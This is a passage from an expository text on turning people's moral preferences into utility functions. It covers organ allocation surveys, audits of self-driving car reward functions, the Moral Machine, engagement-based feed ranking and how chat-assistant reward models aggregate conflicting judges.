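The score of 81% for A over B could mean that everyone chooses A about four times out of five, or that about four fifths of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. Fitting one set of scores to everybody's answers treats disagreement between people as if it were noise.

Rachel Freedman used the same survey answers in a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020). She assumed that the weights people place on youth, light drinking and good health vary, and estimated how they are distributed across the population. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, her program draws a set of weights at random from that distribution and uses it to score everyone who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights represent the surveyed population, not the donor's own views. The program still puts the number of transplants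 ahead of these scores.

She measured success by where each recipient ranked among the eight profiles according to the weights drawn for that donor. The best possible average is 1 and the worst is 8. Over 50 simulated runs, the median was 3.24 with the drawn weights, 3.66 with the single set of scores, and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. About 62% of patients got a kidney in all three versions.

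The drawn weights had a built-in advantage, because the test ranked patients by the same weights that the program was designed to satisfy. The single set of scores was not designed to match those weights. In the simulation, respecting minority views did not reduce the number of transplants, at least under these assumptions. It also softened the most extreme effect of the single function, which gave a kidney to almost every patient like A.

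Because the program draws its weights at random, two identical patients may fare differently. One can defend this as a fair lottery among moral views, in which common views win more often than rare ones. A patient who lost her place to such a draw might still object that chance should not settle a moral question about her. The survey respondents didn't answer any questions about using chance in this way.

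### Twenty people explain their choices

All the methods so far assume that each person has a stable utility function that a survey can uncover. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* by interviewing 20 members of the American public online. They asked each participant to imagine being on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. Participants discussed which attributes should count, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons and explained their choices.

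The patients differed in years of life gained, dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and serious crimes committed. The researchers built the first comparison around two attributes that the participant had called relevant. They took the other two comparisons from an earlier study, in which many people answered the same question differently on different days. Participants split 14 to 6 on one of these and 12 to 8 on the other.

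Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, reasoning that a child who may lose a parent suffers terribly with or without a sibling. Others knew from the briefing that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and gave weight to waiting time only once it reached that range. Two thought dependants mattered only if the patient or the children were young.

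Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then realised that they might indicate quality of life after the transplant and began to use them. Six lacked confidence in their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. Such answers can be inconsistent because someone who has to guess the missing facts may guess differently next time.

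Keswani and colleagues conclude that weighted sums are hard to justify for moral decisions. Their evidence counts against a weighted sum of the raw attributes, in which a second dependant adds as much as the first. But some of it fits a slightly richer utility function. A scale for dependants that jumps from 0 to 1 at the first child can represent the view that having dependants matters but their number doesn't. An interaction term can represent the view that dependants matter only for young patients. Both are part of standard multi-attribute theory.

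One participant reported putting more weight on waiting time when the other attributes were close. This is consistent even with a weighted sum whose weights are fixed, because waiting time decides more choices when the other differences are small.

Ignoring small differences is a more serious problem. One participant looked first at years of life and considered dependants only if the years were close, and several others dropped attributes on which the patients differed only slightly. Suppose someone favours the patient who would gain more years of life, unless the gap is under three years, in which case they favour whoever has waited longer. Lee would gain 14 years and has waited 1, Maya would gain 12 and has waited 3, and Nils would gain 10 and has waited 5. The rule favours Maya over Lee, Nils over Maya, and Lee over Nils. These circular preferences violate the transitivity axiom, so no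 utility function can represent them. Each participant made only three comparisons, so the interviews could not have shown whether anyone would choose in a circle.

Some of the participants' values are also hard to fit into expected utility. Wanting to give a kidney to whoever would gain most, or whoever needs it most urgently, is easy to express as a number attached to an outcome. Giving a patient lower priority for past crimes or heavy drinking is a judgement about past behaviour, which Keswani and colleagues think fits less easily. A designer can list "a patient with a criminal record gets the kidney" as a separate outcome, but must then decide how many years of life that record should offset. Several participants thought it fair to give attributes outside a patient's control little or no weight, or to use them only to break ties.

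Changed opinions are a problem for any utility function, however flexible. A survey taken halfway through the interview would have recorded a weight of zero on working hours for the participant who later took them into account. Defenders can best answer that the later opinion was better informed, so designers should let people think and talk before recording their answers. Bell and colleagues similarly hold that building a utility function helps to form the preferences it records. But discussing the question first also makes the result depend on who leads the discussion and when it stops.

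The interviews are weaker evidence of how badly a weighted sum would predict people's choices. Participants described their own reasoning, which may differ from how they actually decide, and two of the three comparisons came from a list of known hard cases. When interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that adding up weighted attributes was closest to their own. They could say which attributes weighed more, but not by how much. Keswani and colleagues suggest models that apply a person's rules first and use a weighted sum when the rules don't determine a choice. They have not yet tested whether such models predict better.

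### Asking about the whole system

Zilberstein and colleagues think that asking people to choose between two patients mixes up means and ends. The choice is about how to allocate a heart, but people ultimately care about what the allocation system achieves. So the researchers ask people about the system's results and let a program work out which patients should get hearts to achieve them.

Their respondents compared pairs of hypothetical policies described by six results:

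- the average number of life-years that a donated heart adds
- the share of patients without a transplant who are alive a year after joining the list
- the share of patients who get a heart within a year
- the share of patients from disadvantaged communities who get one
- the share of patients who are hard to match, because of their blood type or immune system, who get one
- the average distance that a heart travels.

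In one comparison on the questionnaire, policy B adds 0.7 more life-years per heart than policy A and prevents 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but it performs 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for disadvantaged patients. A respondent can pick A, pick B, or say they are too close to call.

Each of the 26 respondents answered between 17 and 74 questions to set the weights, about 40 on average, and then ten more as a test. The weighted sum learned for each person matched that person's test answers 75.8% of the time. The figure rises to 80% without the 12 answers of "too close to call". It reaches 91.2% if we forgive mistakes on pairs whose utilities differ by no more than 0.1.

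Nobody knows how many of the wrong predictions are due to the weighted sum. Some may be due to respondents answering inconsistently, as studies that repeat moral questions have found people do. Asking some of the test questions twice would have separated the two causes.

The researchers also tested whether language models could predict better than the weighted sum, which ignores the reasons people give. Thirteen respondents had explained at least one answer in writing. Three models (GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-6 Luna and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters) used these explanations and each person's earlier answers to predict the ten test answers. The researchers also tried giving the models the learned weights as a hint, and using a model only when the weighted sum was nearly tied. The best of these combinations got 79.2% right, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum.

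With 13 people answering ten questions each, the difference is 103 correct answers against 107, which is too small to call the weighted sum better. The result does suggest that written reasons add little to a person's answers, at least for these models. But it can't show that the weighted sum is right, because the study did not compare it with obvious alternatives, such as a multiplicative formula, curved scales for each attribute, or the threshold rules from the interviews. The questions that set the weights were also designed on the assumption that the weighted sum was right.

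### How much better is the optimised policy?

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights of all 26 people to get a single utility function. With these averages, one more life-year per heart is worth about 4 percentage points of survival on the waiting list, or 14 to 15 points in the transplant rate of disadvantaged patients.

They then trained a neural network on records from January to March 2019 to imitate the allocation that would have been best under this function if every heart and patient had been known in advance. This policy scores each patient by predicted life-years gained plus a learned correction for the other five goals. Using records from April to December 2019, they compared it with the current American policy, which sorts patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood match and distance, and with a greedy rule that always picks the patient with the largest predicted gain in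 life-years.

| Result | Scale | Average weight | Current policy | Greedy rule | Optimised policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years per heart | 5 to 22 | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the list | 50 to 100% | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 40 to 100% | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged | 20 to 80% | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
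| Transplant rate, hard to match | 20 to 80% | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 0 to 1,000 | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Competitive ratio | | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

The competitive ratio is a policy's utility divided by the utility of the best allocation in hindsight, both calculated with the function that the policy was trained to maximise. It therefore measures how well the policy maximises that function. Zilberstein and colleagues present the rise from 0.66 to 0.95 as evidence that the optimised policy is much better aligned with human values, but the ratio cannot show whether the function captures what people value. The evidence on that comes from the test questions.

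The ratio also depends on where the utility function's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Here zero is the bottom of all six scales, such as 50% survival on the waiting list, and no policy in the simulation came near that level. If the survival scale had started at 80%, with each percentage point worth as much as before, every utility would be 0.168 lower, though the policies would be just as good. The ratio would then be 0.47 for the current policy, 0.88 for the greedy rule and 0.92 for the optimised policy.

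The optimised policy closes 84% of the gap between the current policy and the best in hindsight, and the greedy rule closes 77%. These percentages don't depend on where the utility scale's zero is set.

So the greedy rule, which needs no survey, gets most of the benefit. Life-years alone account for about nine tenths of the optimised policy's gain over the current one. Survival on the waiting list has the second-largest weight, but it barely affects the comparison because it is nearly the same under every policy. Compared with the greedy rule, using the survey mainly raises the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients by 5.4 points and for patients who are hard to match by 3.3 points, while losing about 0.1 life-years per heart. A rule based on life-years alone would not make that trade, but someone who cares about fairness might well think it worthwhile.

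The difference in utility between these two policies is only 0.011, though. Nearly a quarter of the test answers went against the learned functions, and some of those answers involved utility differences of more than 0.1. Errors in individual weights may cancel out in the average, but it would be easy to check directly by showing people the results of the greedy and optimised policies and asking which they prefer.

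The gain in life-years may also be smaller than it looks. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so the simulator relies on a statistical model of survival. The greedy rule and the optimised policy both use predicted life-years to pick patients. If the model overestimates the benefit for some patients, these policies will tend to pick them, and the simulator will count years that nobody would live. The current policy doesn't use those predictions, so its total isn't inflated in this way. The survival model's data also run to 2022, so they cover the months of the test.

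### Whose values, and what about risk?

The 26 respondents came from academic communities. Fourteen had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the American Northeast. Another 22 people quit the questionnaire after an average of about eight questions, and the researchers excluded them. If people who find such trade-offs objectionable or confusing are more likely to quit, the sample over-represents people whose values fit the method. The researchers note that 26 is about the number of large heart transplant centres in the United States, but that is not evidence that the group resembles patients, surgeons or the public.

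The 26 people also disagreed among themselves. The average weight on hard-to-match patients was 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have cared about them a lot while most cared little. Averaging the weights maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, provided each person's scale counts equally. The researchers mention fairness-aware rules as an alternative, and Freedman's random draws would be another.

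Every policy in the study had fixed results, so we can't infer from the answers which gambles people would accept, just as we couldn't from the planner's choices between sure programmes. The learned function gives the same score to a policy with an even chance of adding 14 or 6 life-years per heart and a policy certain to add 10, though a health minister might reasonably prefer the certain one.

The questionnaire lists only the mean number of life-years gained, so the learned function doesn't account for how those years are spread among the recipients. It therefore assumes risk neutrality about years of life, the same assumption that caused problems for quality-adjusted life years. Adding an attribute such as the share of recipients who die within a year would partly address this, but would require more questions.

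### Choosing between patients or between policies

Questions about whole policies have an advantage over questions about patients because they show the consequences to the people whose values are supposed to count. In the kidney exchange, the public's weights mainly affected patients with hard-to-match blood types, and some respondents might have objected if the survey had shown them that result. Asking about policies also gives an optimiser an objective. Weights for patients only rank today's patients, and can't determine whether to hold back a heart that a patient with rarer needs may require next week.

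The disadvantage of judging a policy by six totals is that they leave out how it treats individual patients. Two policies with identical totals count as equally good, even if one passes over people with criminal records. Several of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed would call that justice and others would call it discrimination, but respondents in the heart study could not express either view. The same problem arises with attributes such as race. People in the open-ended kidney survey could name attributes that should not count, and a designer can enforce such a ban only by constraining how the system treats individual patients.

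It therefore makes sense to ask people which facts about a patient a program may use, and separately which overall results they want from it. The heart study partly follows this approach, since its simulator enforces medical compatibility and distance limits before the program chooses, but it doesn't ask anyone which patient attributes the neural network may take into account.

A patient who is passed over for a lung could also get a clearer explanation than one passed over for a heart under the optimised policy. The lung patient can in principle see her points for urgency and distance and check the sum. The heart patient would learn that a neural network had adjusted her predicted life-years by some amount. The six weights that shaped the network are easy to read, but she could not use them to work out why she was passed over.

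In the interviews, 13 of the 20 people thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. Some wanted a person to make every final decision. In a kidney exchange, a surgeon can veto a proposed match, but nobody can check by hand whether a better set of trades exists among hundreds of patient-donor pairs. People therefore exert most of their control through the rules and weights they set before the program runs.

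## What trade-offs do the reward functions of self-driving cars imply?

Researchers in the organ studies asked people for the weights, but engineers who train a car by reinforcement learning have often chosen the weights themselves, adding points for each metre of progress and subtracting points for a collision. We can use expected utility theory to calculate how much collision risk would be worth taking for a given amount of progress under those weights.

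### Three trips and one probability

Imagine three trips. In one the car arrives, in another it stays parked, and in another it crashes halfway. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order. Suppose a reward function gives them totals of 1, 0 and −4. By the continuity axiom, some lottery between arriving and crashing is exactly as good as staying parked, just as some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam was as good as Bangkok. If p is the chance of arriving, then

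p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 0, so p = 0.8

A car that maximises this function will set off whenever the chance of a crash is below 20%, or one crash in five trips. At that limit, if each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway through, the car drives four full trips and one half trip per crash, or 45 km.

The car is indifferent between driving and staying parked when the number of completed trips per crash is (U_parked − U_crash)/(U_arrive − U_parked). If arriving is worth 1 and staying parked is worth 0, a designer who wants the car to accept no more than one crash in 10,000 trips must set the crash at −9,999 or lower. The ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the totals, so analysts can compare functions with different points systems.

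### An audit of published functions

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this test to research on reinforcement learning for driving. They reviewed 19 papers, studied ten closely, and could estimate the three totals for nine. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the trip with the crash a higher total than staying parked, so they favour driving at any crash rate, even 100%.

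One of the seven came with CARLA, an open driving simulator. It awards one point per metre towards the destination and takes off 0.00002 points for complete collision damage, which is the value of a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The other two functions put the trips in the right order:

| Function | Arrive | Parked | Crash | Accepts up to | Km per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 1 km route | 1,003 | 0 | 501 | Any crash rate | None |
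| Driving through a crowd, 40 m route | −31.4 | −120 | −2,342 | 1 crash in 26 trips | 1.02 |
| Crossing a junction, 20 m route | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 1 crash in 6 trips | 0.11 |

(For the crowd function, the appendix prints a crash total of −515.7, but the published crash rate requires the −2,342 that follows from the function's formula.)

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with American drivers aged 16–17 and 50–60, the groups with the fewest and the most kilometres per crash. They also roughly estimated the figure for drunk 16–17-year-olds by multiplying the teenagers' crash risk by 37, which gives about 2,000 km per crash. Under the most cautious of the nine functions, a car would be acceptable even if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. For the junction function to set even the drunk teenagers' crash rate as its limit, its crash total would have to be about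 −180,000 instead of −10.1.

The estimates depend on guesses by Knox and colleagues about some route lengths, and on their assumption that a parked car in the junction task loses points until the 20-second limit runs out. If a car that never enters the task gets 0 instead, the junction function allows one crash in about 14 trips, or 0.26 km per crash. Junctions are also more dangerous per kilometre than the average road, so a comparison with all human driving is harsh. But neither point comes close to explaining a gap of several thousandfold. One of the seven functions that ranked the crash above staying parked was for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge it by the standards of real roads.

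### Why the crash penalties were so small

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. A large crash penalty makes this harder. The car crashes constantly early in training, so with a large penalty it may correctly learn that it should not move. A small penalty therefore doesn't imply that the researchers thought little of human life.

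Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that how bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the car drives today. They suggest starting with a competent driving program, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward functions scored driving habits as well as results, for example by rewarding cars for staying in the centre of the lane or penalising them for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Some of the numbers in such a function reflect values and others are there to help the car learn, so we can't infer anyone's trade-offs from them.

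Even an attribute that clearly belongs in the reward function can be hard to define. Suppose a car is rewarded for the share of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway would then score the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they begin. Knox and colleagues would prefer the taxi that cancels, as would most passengers. Half a journey may be worse than no journey, but this measure gives the first half as much credit as the second.

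Another suggestion is to express every attribute in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars, a figure it uses to value small reductions in the risk of death. If a trip is worth 20 dollars to the passenger and a death is the only other thing that counts, the car should drive only if it kills someone less than once in 580,000 trips. Using money forces the designer to state the trade-off, but people dispute the price of a life, and the designer also has to set prices for things like frightening a passenger.

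### What driving researchers do now

The functions in the audit date from 2017 to 2020, but some researchers still optimise a hand-written score, with more attention to its parts. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) describes a planner trained on a rule-based score with parts for safety, progress and comfort. Without the progress part, the planner scored 98.6 for avoiding collisions but drove inefficiently, a milder version of the car that won't move. Adding the other parts made it drive more smoothly and head for its goal while still putting safety first. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give progress.

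Instead of combining the objectives into a single number, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks them by priority and learns the distribution of results as well as their average. A strict ranking would violate continuity, because no amount of progress could make up for any extra risk of a crash. A car that followed it would stay parked. For the car to drive, the designer has to treat small differences in risk as ties, and the threshold for "small" is then the trade-off to look for in the audit.

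A third approach borrows preference learning from the training of language models. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to planned driving paths. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) uses moments when a person steps in, and *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses human takeovers of a driving system, which its subtitle calls imperfect data.

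A safety driver's takeovers, like the commuter's choices of route, reflect her beliefs as well as her preferences, because she may grab the wheel over a small risk that she wrongly thinks is large. Knox and colleagues point out that takeovers often prevent collisions, so a nervous safety driver can make a car score worse on miles per takeover and better on miles per collision. A system that learns from her takeovers may learn her nervousness as well as her judgement.

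A reward function that is learned, as in inverse reinforcement learning, still needs an audit. Knox and colleagues see no way to check a learned function without already knowing the right one, and they consider blindly trusting the result unacceptable in a car. The test of three trips also works as a partial check on learned functions.

### Moral weights from an online game

When a crash is unavoidable, a car's options may differ only in who gets hurt. Researchers have used the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, to try to learn how the public weighs these harms. The website shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups the car should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

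Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include babies, doctors, criminals and dogs. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 test six attributes twice each: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The program also varies whether the car must swerve, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

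The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People spared the young in roughly three choices out of four, 49 percentage points more often than the old. This preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a group of largely Latin American ones. It also conflicts with the rules a German government commission proposed in 2017, which forbid any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers must follow public opinion, but they warn of a backlash when a car that ignores age kills a child.

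Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the answers into a decision procedure for cars. They used 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million people. They modelled each person's utility for an outcome as a weighted sum of 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether the pedestrians are crossing illegally, plus a random error. This closely resembles the noisy choice model, but the errors are normally distributed instead of Gumbel distributed. They estimated a set of weights for each person and averaged them. In an emergency that no technical solution or legal rule could resolve, the car would choose the option with the highest utility under the average weights.

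They also proved that if the average model represents the public, the option it gives the highest utility wins or ties for first under every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never ranks an option lower because it gained support. The theorem does not cover the averaging, which can override a majority. For example, if one voter has a weight of 3 in favour of sparing the young and two have weights of −1, the average is 1/3, so the car spares the young although two of the three voters would spare the old.

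The researchers compared the average model's choice with the winner of a vote among the individual models to see how often averaging changes the result. The two agreed in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure agreement between models, not how accurately the system predicts people's answers.

The individual models are the weaker part. Because each person gave about 14 answers, many different sets of 23 weights fit those answers equally well. In simulations with 20 features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter picked the right winner only 74.6% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few answers and cite later work that improves predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution. They also cite a food-donation project in which many participants answered up to 100 questions and the models correctly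 predicted about 90% of their comparisons.

### What a forced choice leaves out

The Moral Machine doesn't let people say that an attribute should not count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked Americans and Britons similar questions, but gave about half of the participants the extra option of treating both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. With the extra option, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

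The option to treat people equally didn't mention killing, which might have made it more attractive, so Bigman and Gray reworded it in a second study to have the car decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), though 53.1% wanted it to favour people who obey the law.

A weighted sum fitted to the forced answers would give women a positive weight, and nearly everyone in the second group would object to a car that used it. The forced answers are still real preferences, perhaps about which death is sadder, but they don't show which facts people would allow a car to use. Awad and colleagues replied that policymakers benefit from knowing citizens' preferences. That is a good defence of the survey as a description of those preferences, and *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports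 that Awad said description was its original purpose. It is a weaker defence of building the answers into a car.

The dilemmas also differ from driving because every death in them is certain. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* notes that such stark dilemmas are rare. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Noothigattu and colleagues list the lack of probabilities and degrees of harm among their limitations. As with the planner's sure programmes, we can't infer from the answers which gambles people would accept, or how they would compare a broken leg with a death. A real car has to weigh small chances of both.

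Azim Shariff, one of the Moral Machine's designers, answered this objection in Inside Science. A car's exact position in its lane seems to raise no moral question on any one trip, but over millions or billions of trips it determines whether more cyclists or more passengers die. He calls this the statistical trolley problem. He is right that the trade-off exists, and the audit of reward functions shows that a function implies one even if its designer never thought about it. But people's answers about deaths that are certain don't necessarily measure this trade-off correctly, because spreading risk raises a question of fairness that the game didn't cover.

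### Sharing risk between road users

Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist. If it keeps right, the risk of death is 3 in a billion for the cyclist and 1 in a billion for the passenger. If it moves left, towards oncoming traffic, the risk is 2.2 in a billion for each. A reward function that counts both deaths equally favours keeping right, because the total risk is 4 in a billion rather than 4.4. Someone who thinks the cyclist should not bear three quarters of the risk would move left.

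No fixed pair of weights on the two deaths can represent this preference for sharing risk evenly. A weight above 1.5 on the cyclist's death makes the car move left, as the preference requires. But if we reverse the first option, so that the passenger bears a risk of 3 and the cyclist 1, the same weight makes the car choose the uneven option, while someone who cares about even shares would still choose 2.2 each. The designer has to make the division of risk part of the outcome, or handle it separately when planning the car's path.

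*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner designed to distribute risk fairly among everyone on the road and to put into practice the 20 recommendations of an expert group convened by the European Commission.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) objects that such planners calculate everyone's risk from the car's own point of view. That calculation can include the car's plan to move left, which a cyclist has to guess. In tests of a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users, the calculated risks generally differed by perspective, so a manoeuvre that lowers the risk calculated from the car's perspective may raise the risk calculated from the cyclist's. When the car's plans were hard for others to predict, the new planner drove more conservatively.

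## Does the approach work for recommender systems and chat assistants?

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products each user sees. Many rank items by a weighted sum, as the reward functions for cars do, but the attributes are things the user might do next. For example, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of action, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Such a rule treats engagement as utility, on the assumption that people engage with what they want to see.

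The weights a feed algorithm gives to user actions imply trade-offs, just as a crash penalty does. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that ratio, a post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 27 × 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.64. It ranks above a post with a 60% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, which scores 0.60. This ranking makes sense only if a reply shows that the user was glad to see the post, but some replies are arguments.

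### A bowl of potato chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform that cared only about its users' happiness could still fail them by maximising engagement. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

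In their model, a user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a considered side, system 2. Four numbers describe her session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is the value of whatever she would otherwise do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item grips system 1, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

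While system 2 wants more, she gains v − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to her and each costs her W, but system 1 keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. So

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

System 2 decides beforehand whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected utility is negative. The table shows what happens when the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, with v = 1.4, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

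| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because she quits | 0 |

A platform that keeps whichever version produces the longest sessions will end up at p = 0.8, where she gets no net benefit from her visits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit when items differ only in moreishness. Engagement rises in every test up to that point, but if p goes any higher, she deletes the app.

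Sessions of 14 items can also be a good sign. If p were 0 and q rose to about 0.93, she would still see 14 items on average, but her utility would be 5.6. The platform can't tell these cases apart from the average session length. The least moreish content isn't always best for her, either. If v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to p, her utility is highest, at 5, when p is 0.5. Session length peaks when p is about 0.88, where her utility is again 0.

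Kleinberg and colleagues take system 2's preferences to be the person's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer can't avoid normative assumptions of this kind, but someone who thinks an hour of idle scrolling is a good way to rest might reject this one. The model also can't show how often real platforms are in the bad case.

### Asking users about their feeds

Milli and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users about their feeds in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and covered the screen so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from the accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter.

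Twitter's own randomised tests had found that ranking posts by engagement makes people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues found that users rated the posts it chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest posts, and rated its political posts 0.18 lower. Those political posts expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Its choices overall showed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24) and left readers with a worse opinion of them (0.17). So engagement is a poor guide to which political posts people say they want, but the small positive result overall suggests that it doesn't mislead on every subject.

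The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by picking the ten posts, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without pushing out posts from the other side.

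The study used only twenty posts per person, about half of them selected by engagement ranking. A platform could search thousands of posts for civil ones from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered a single point in time.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found less sign of an echo chamber. Among the young adults it studied, feeds that people curated themselves resembled the engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, but they contained about as much content from across the political spectrum. Like the Twitter study, it drew on a small pool of posts. Nearly a third of the people interviewed were also political independents, who may be more open to both sides.

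Epstein and colleagues examined the weights as a possible source of the mismatch. They surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values in their posts. Users' own values correlated positively (0.30) with the values in posts by the accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with the values the ranking algorithm promoted. The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

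Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well. Replies matched them much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07), perhaps because people reply to posts they object to. If X gives replies a large weight, it will show people more such posts. Epstein and colleagues present this as a possible cause that still needs testing, and they had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Still, a platform could easily try giving replies less weight.

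Designers can also start from stated values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that surveys each user's values, sets ranking weights from the answers, and re-ranks the posts in her existing feed. Some platforms already combine survey answers with engagement data. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and include the prediction in the ranking, and that this can improve user retention. But few people answer surveys, so engagement data still dominate.

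### One reward model, many judges

Developers of chat assistants usually do ask people what they prefer and fit a reward model to their comparisons with the noisy choice formula. But the comparisons come from many people and many kinds of request, and the reward model puts them all on one scale. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what this training computes when the data omit something that influenced the judgments, such as the judge's income or instructions. They call the missing information hidden context.

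Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the judges have high incomes and slightly prefer a reply that leaves it out, which has a utility of 6 for them, to one that mentions it, which has a utility of 5. The other 20% need the money, and for them the reply that mentions the grant has a utility of 20 and the other has 0. The average utility is 8 with the grant and 4.8 without. But each comparison records only which reply a person preferred, not how much it mattered to her. Since 80% of the comparisons favour the reply without the grant, the reward model scores that reply higher, by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

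The general result is that the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers a given reply to another. The Borda count voting rule ranks candidates in an equivalent way. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of replies and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

A reward model can even go wrong when the majority and the average agree. Suppose 60% of the judges need financial aid, and there are three possible replies:

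| Reply | Utility if aid is needed (60%) | Utility if not (40%) | Average utility | Average share of comparisons won | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant information | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Essay tips | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Campus history | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |

Grant information has the highest average utility and beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. But essay tips beat campus history every time, so they win 70% of their comparisons overall and the reward model ranks them first. It predicts that 58% of people will choose essay tips over grant information, but only 40% did.

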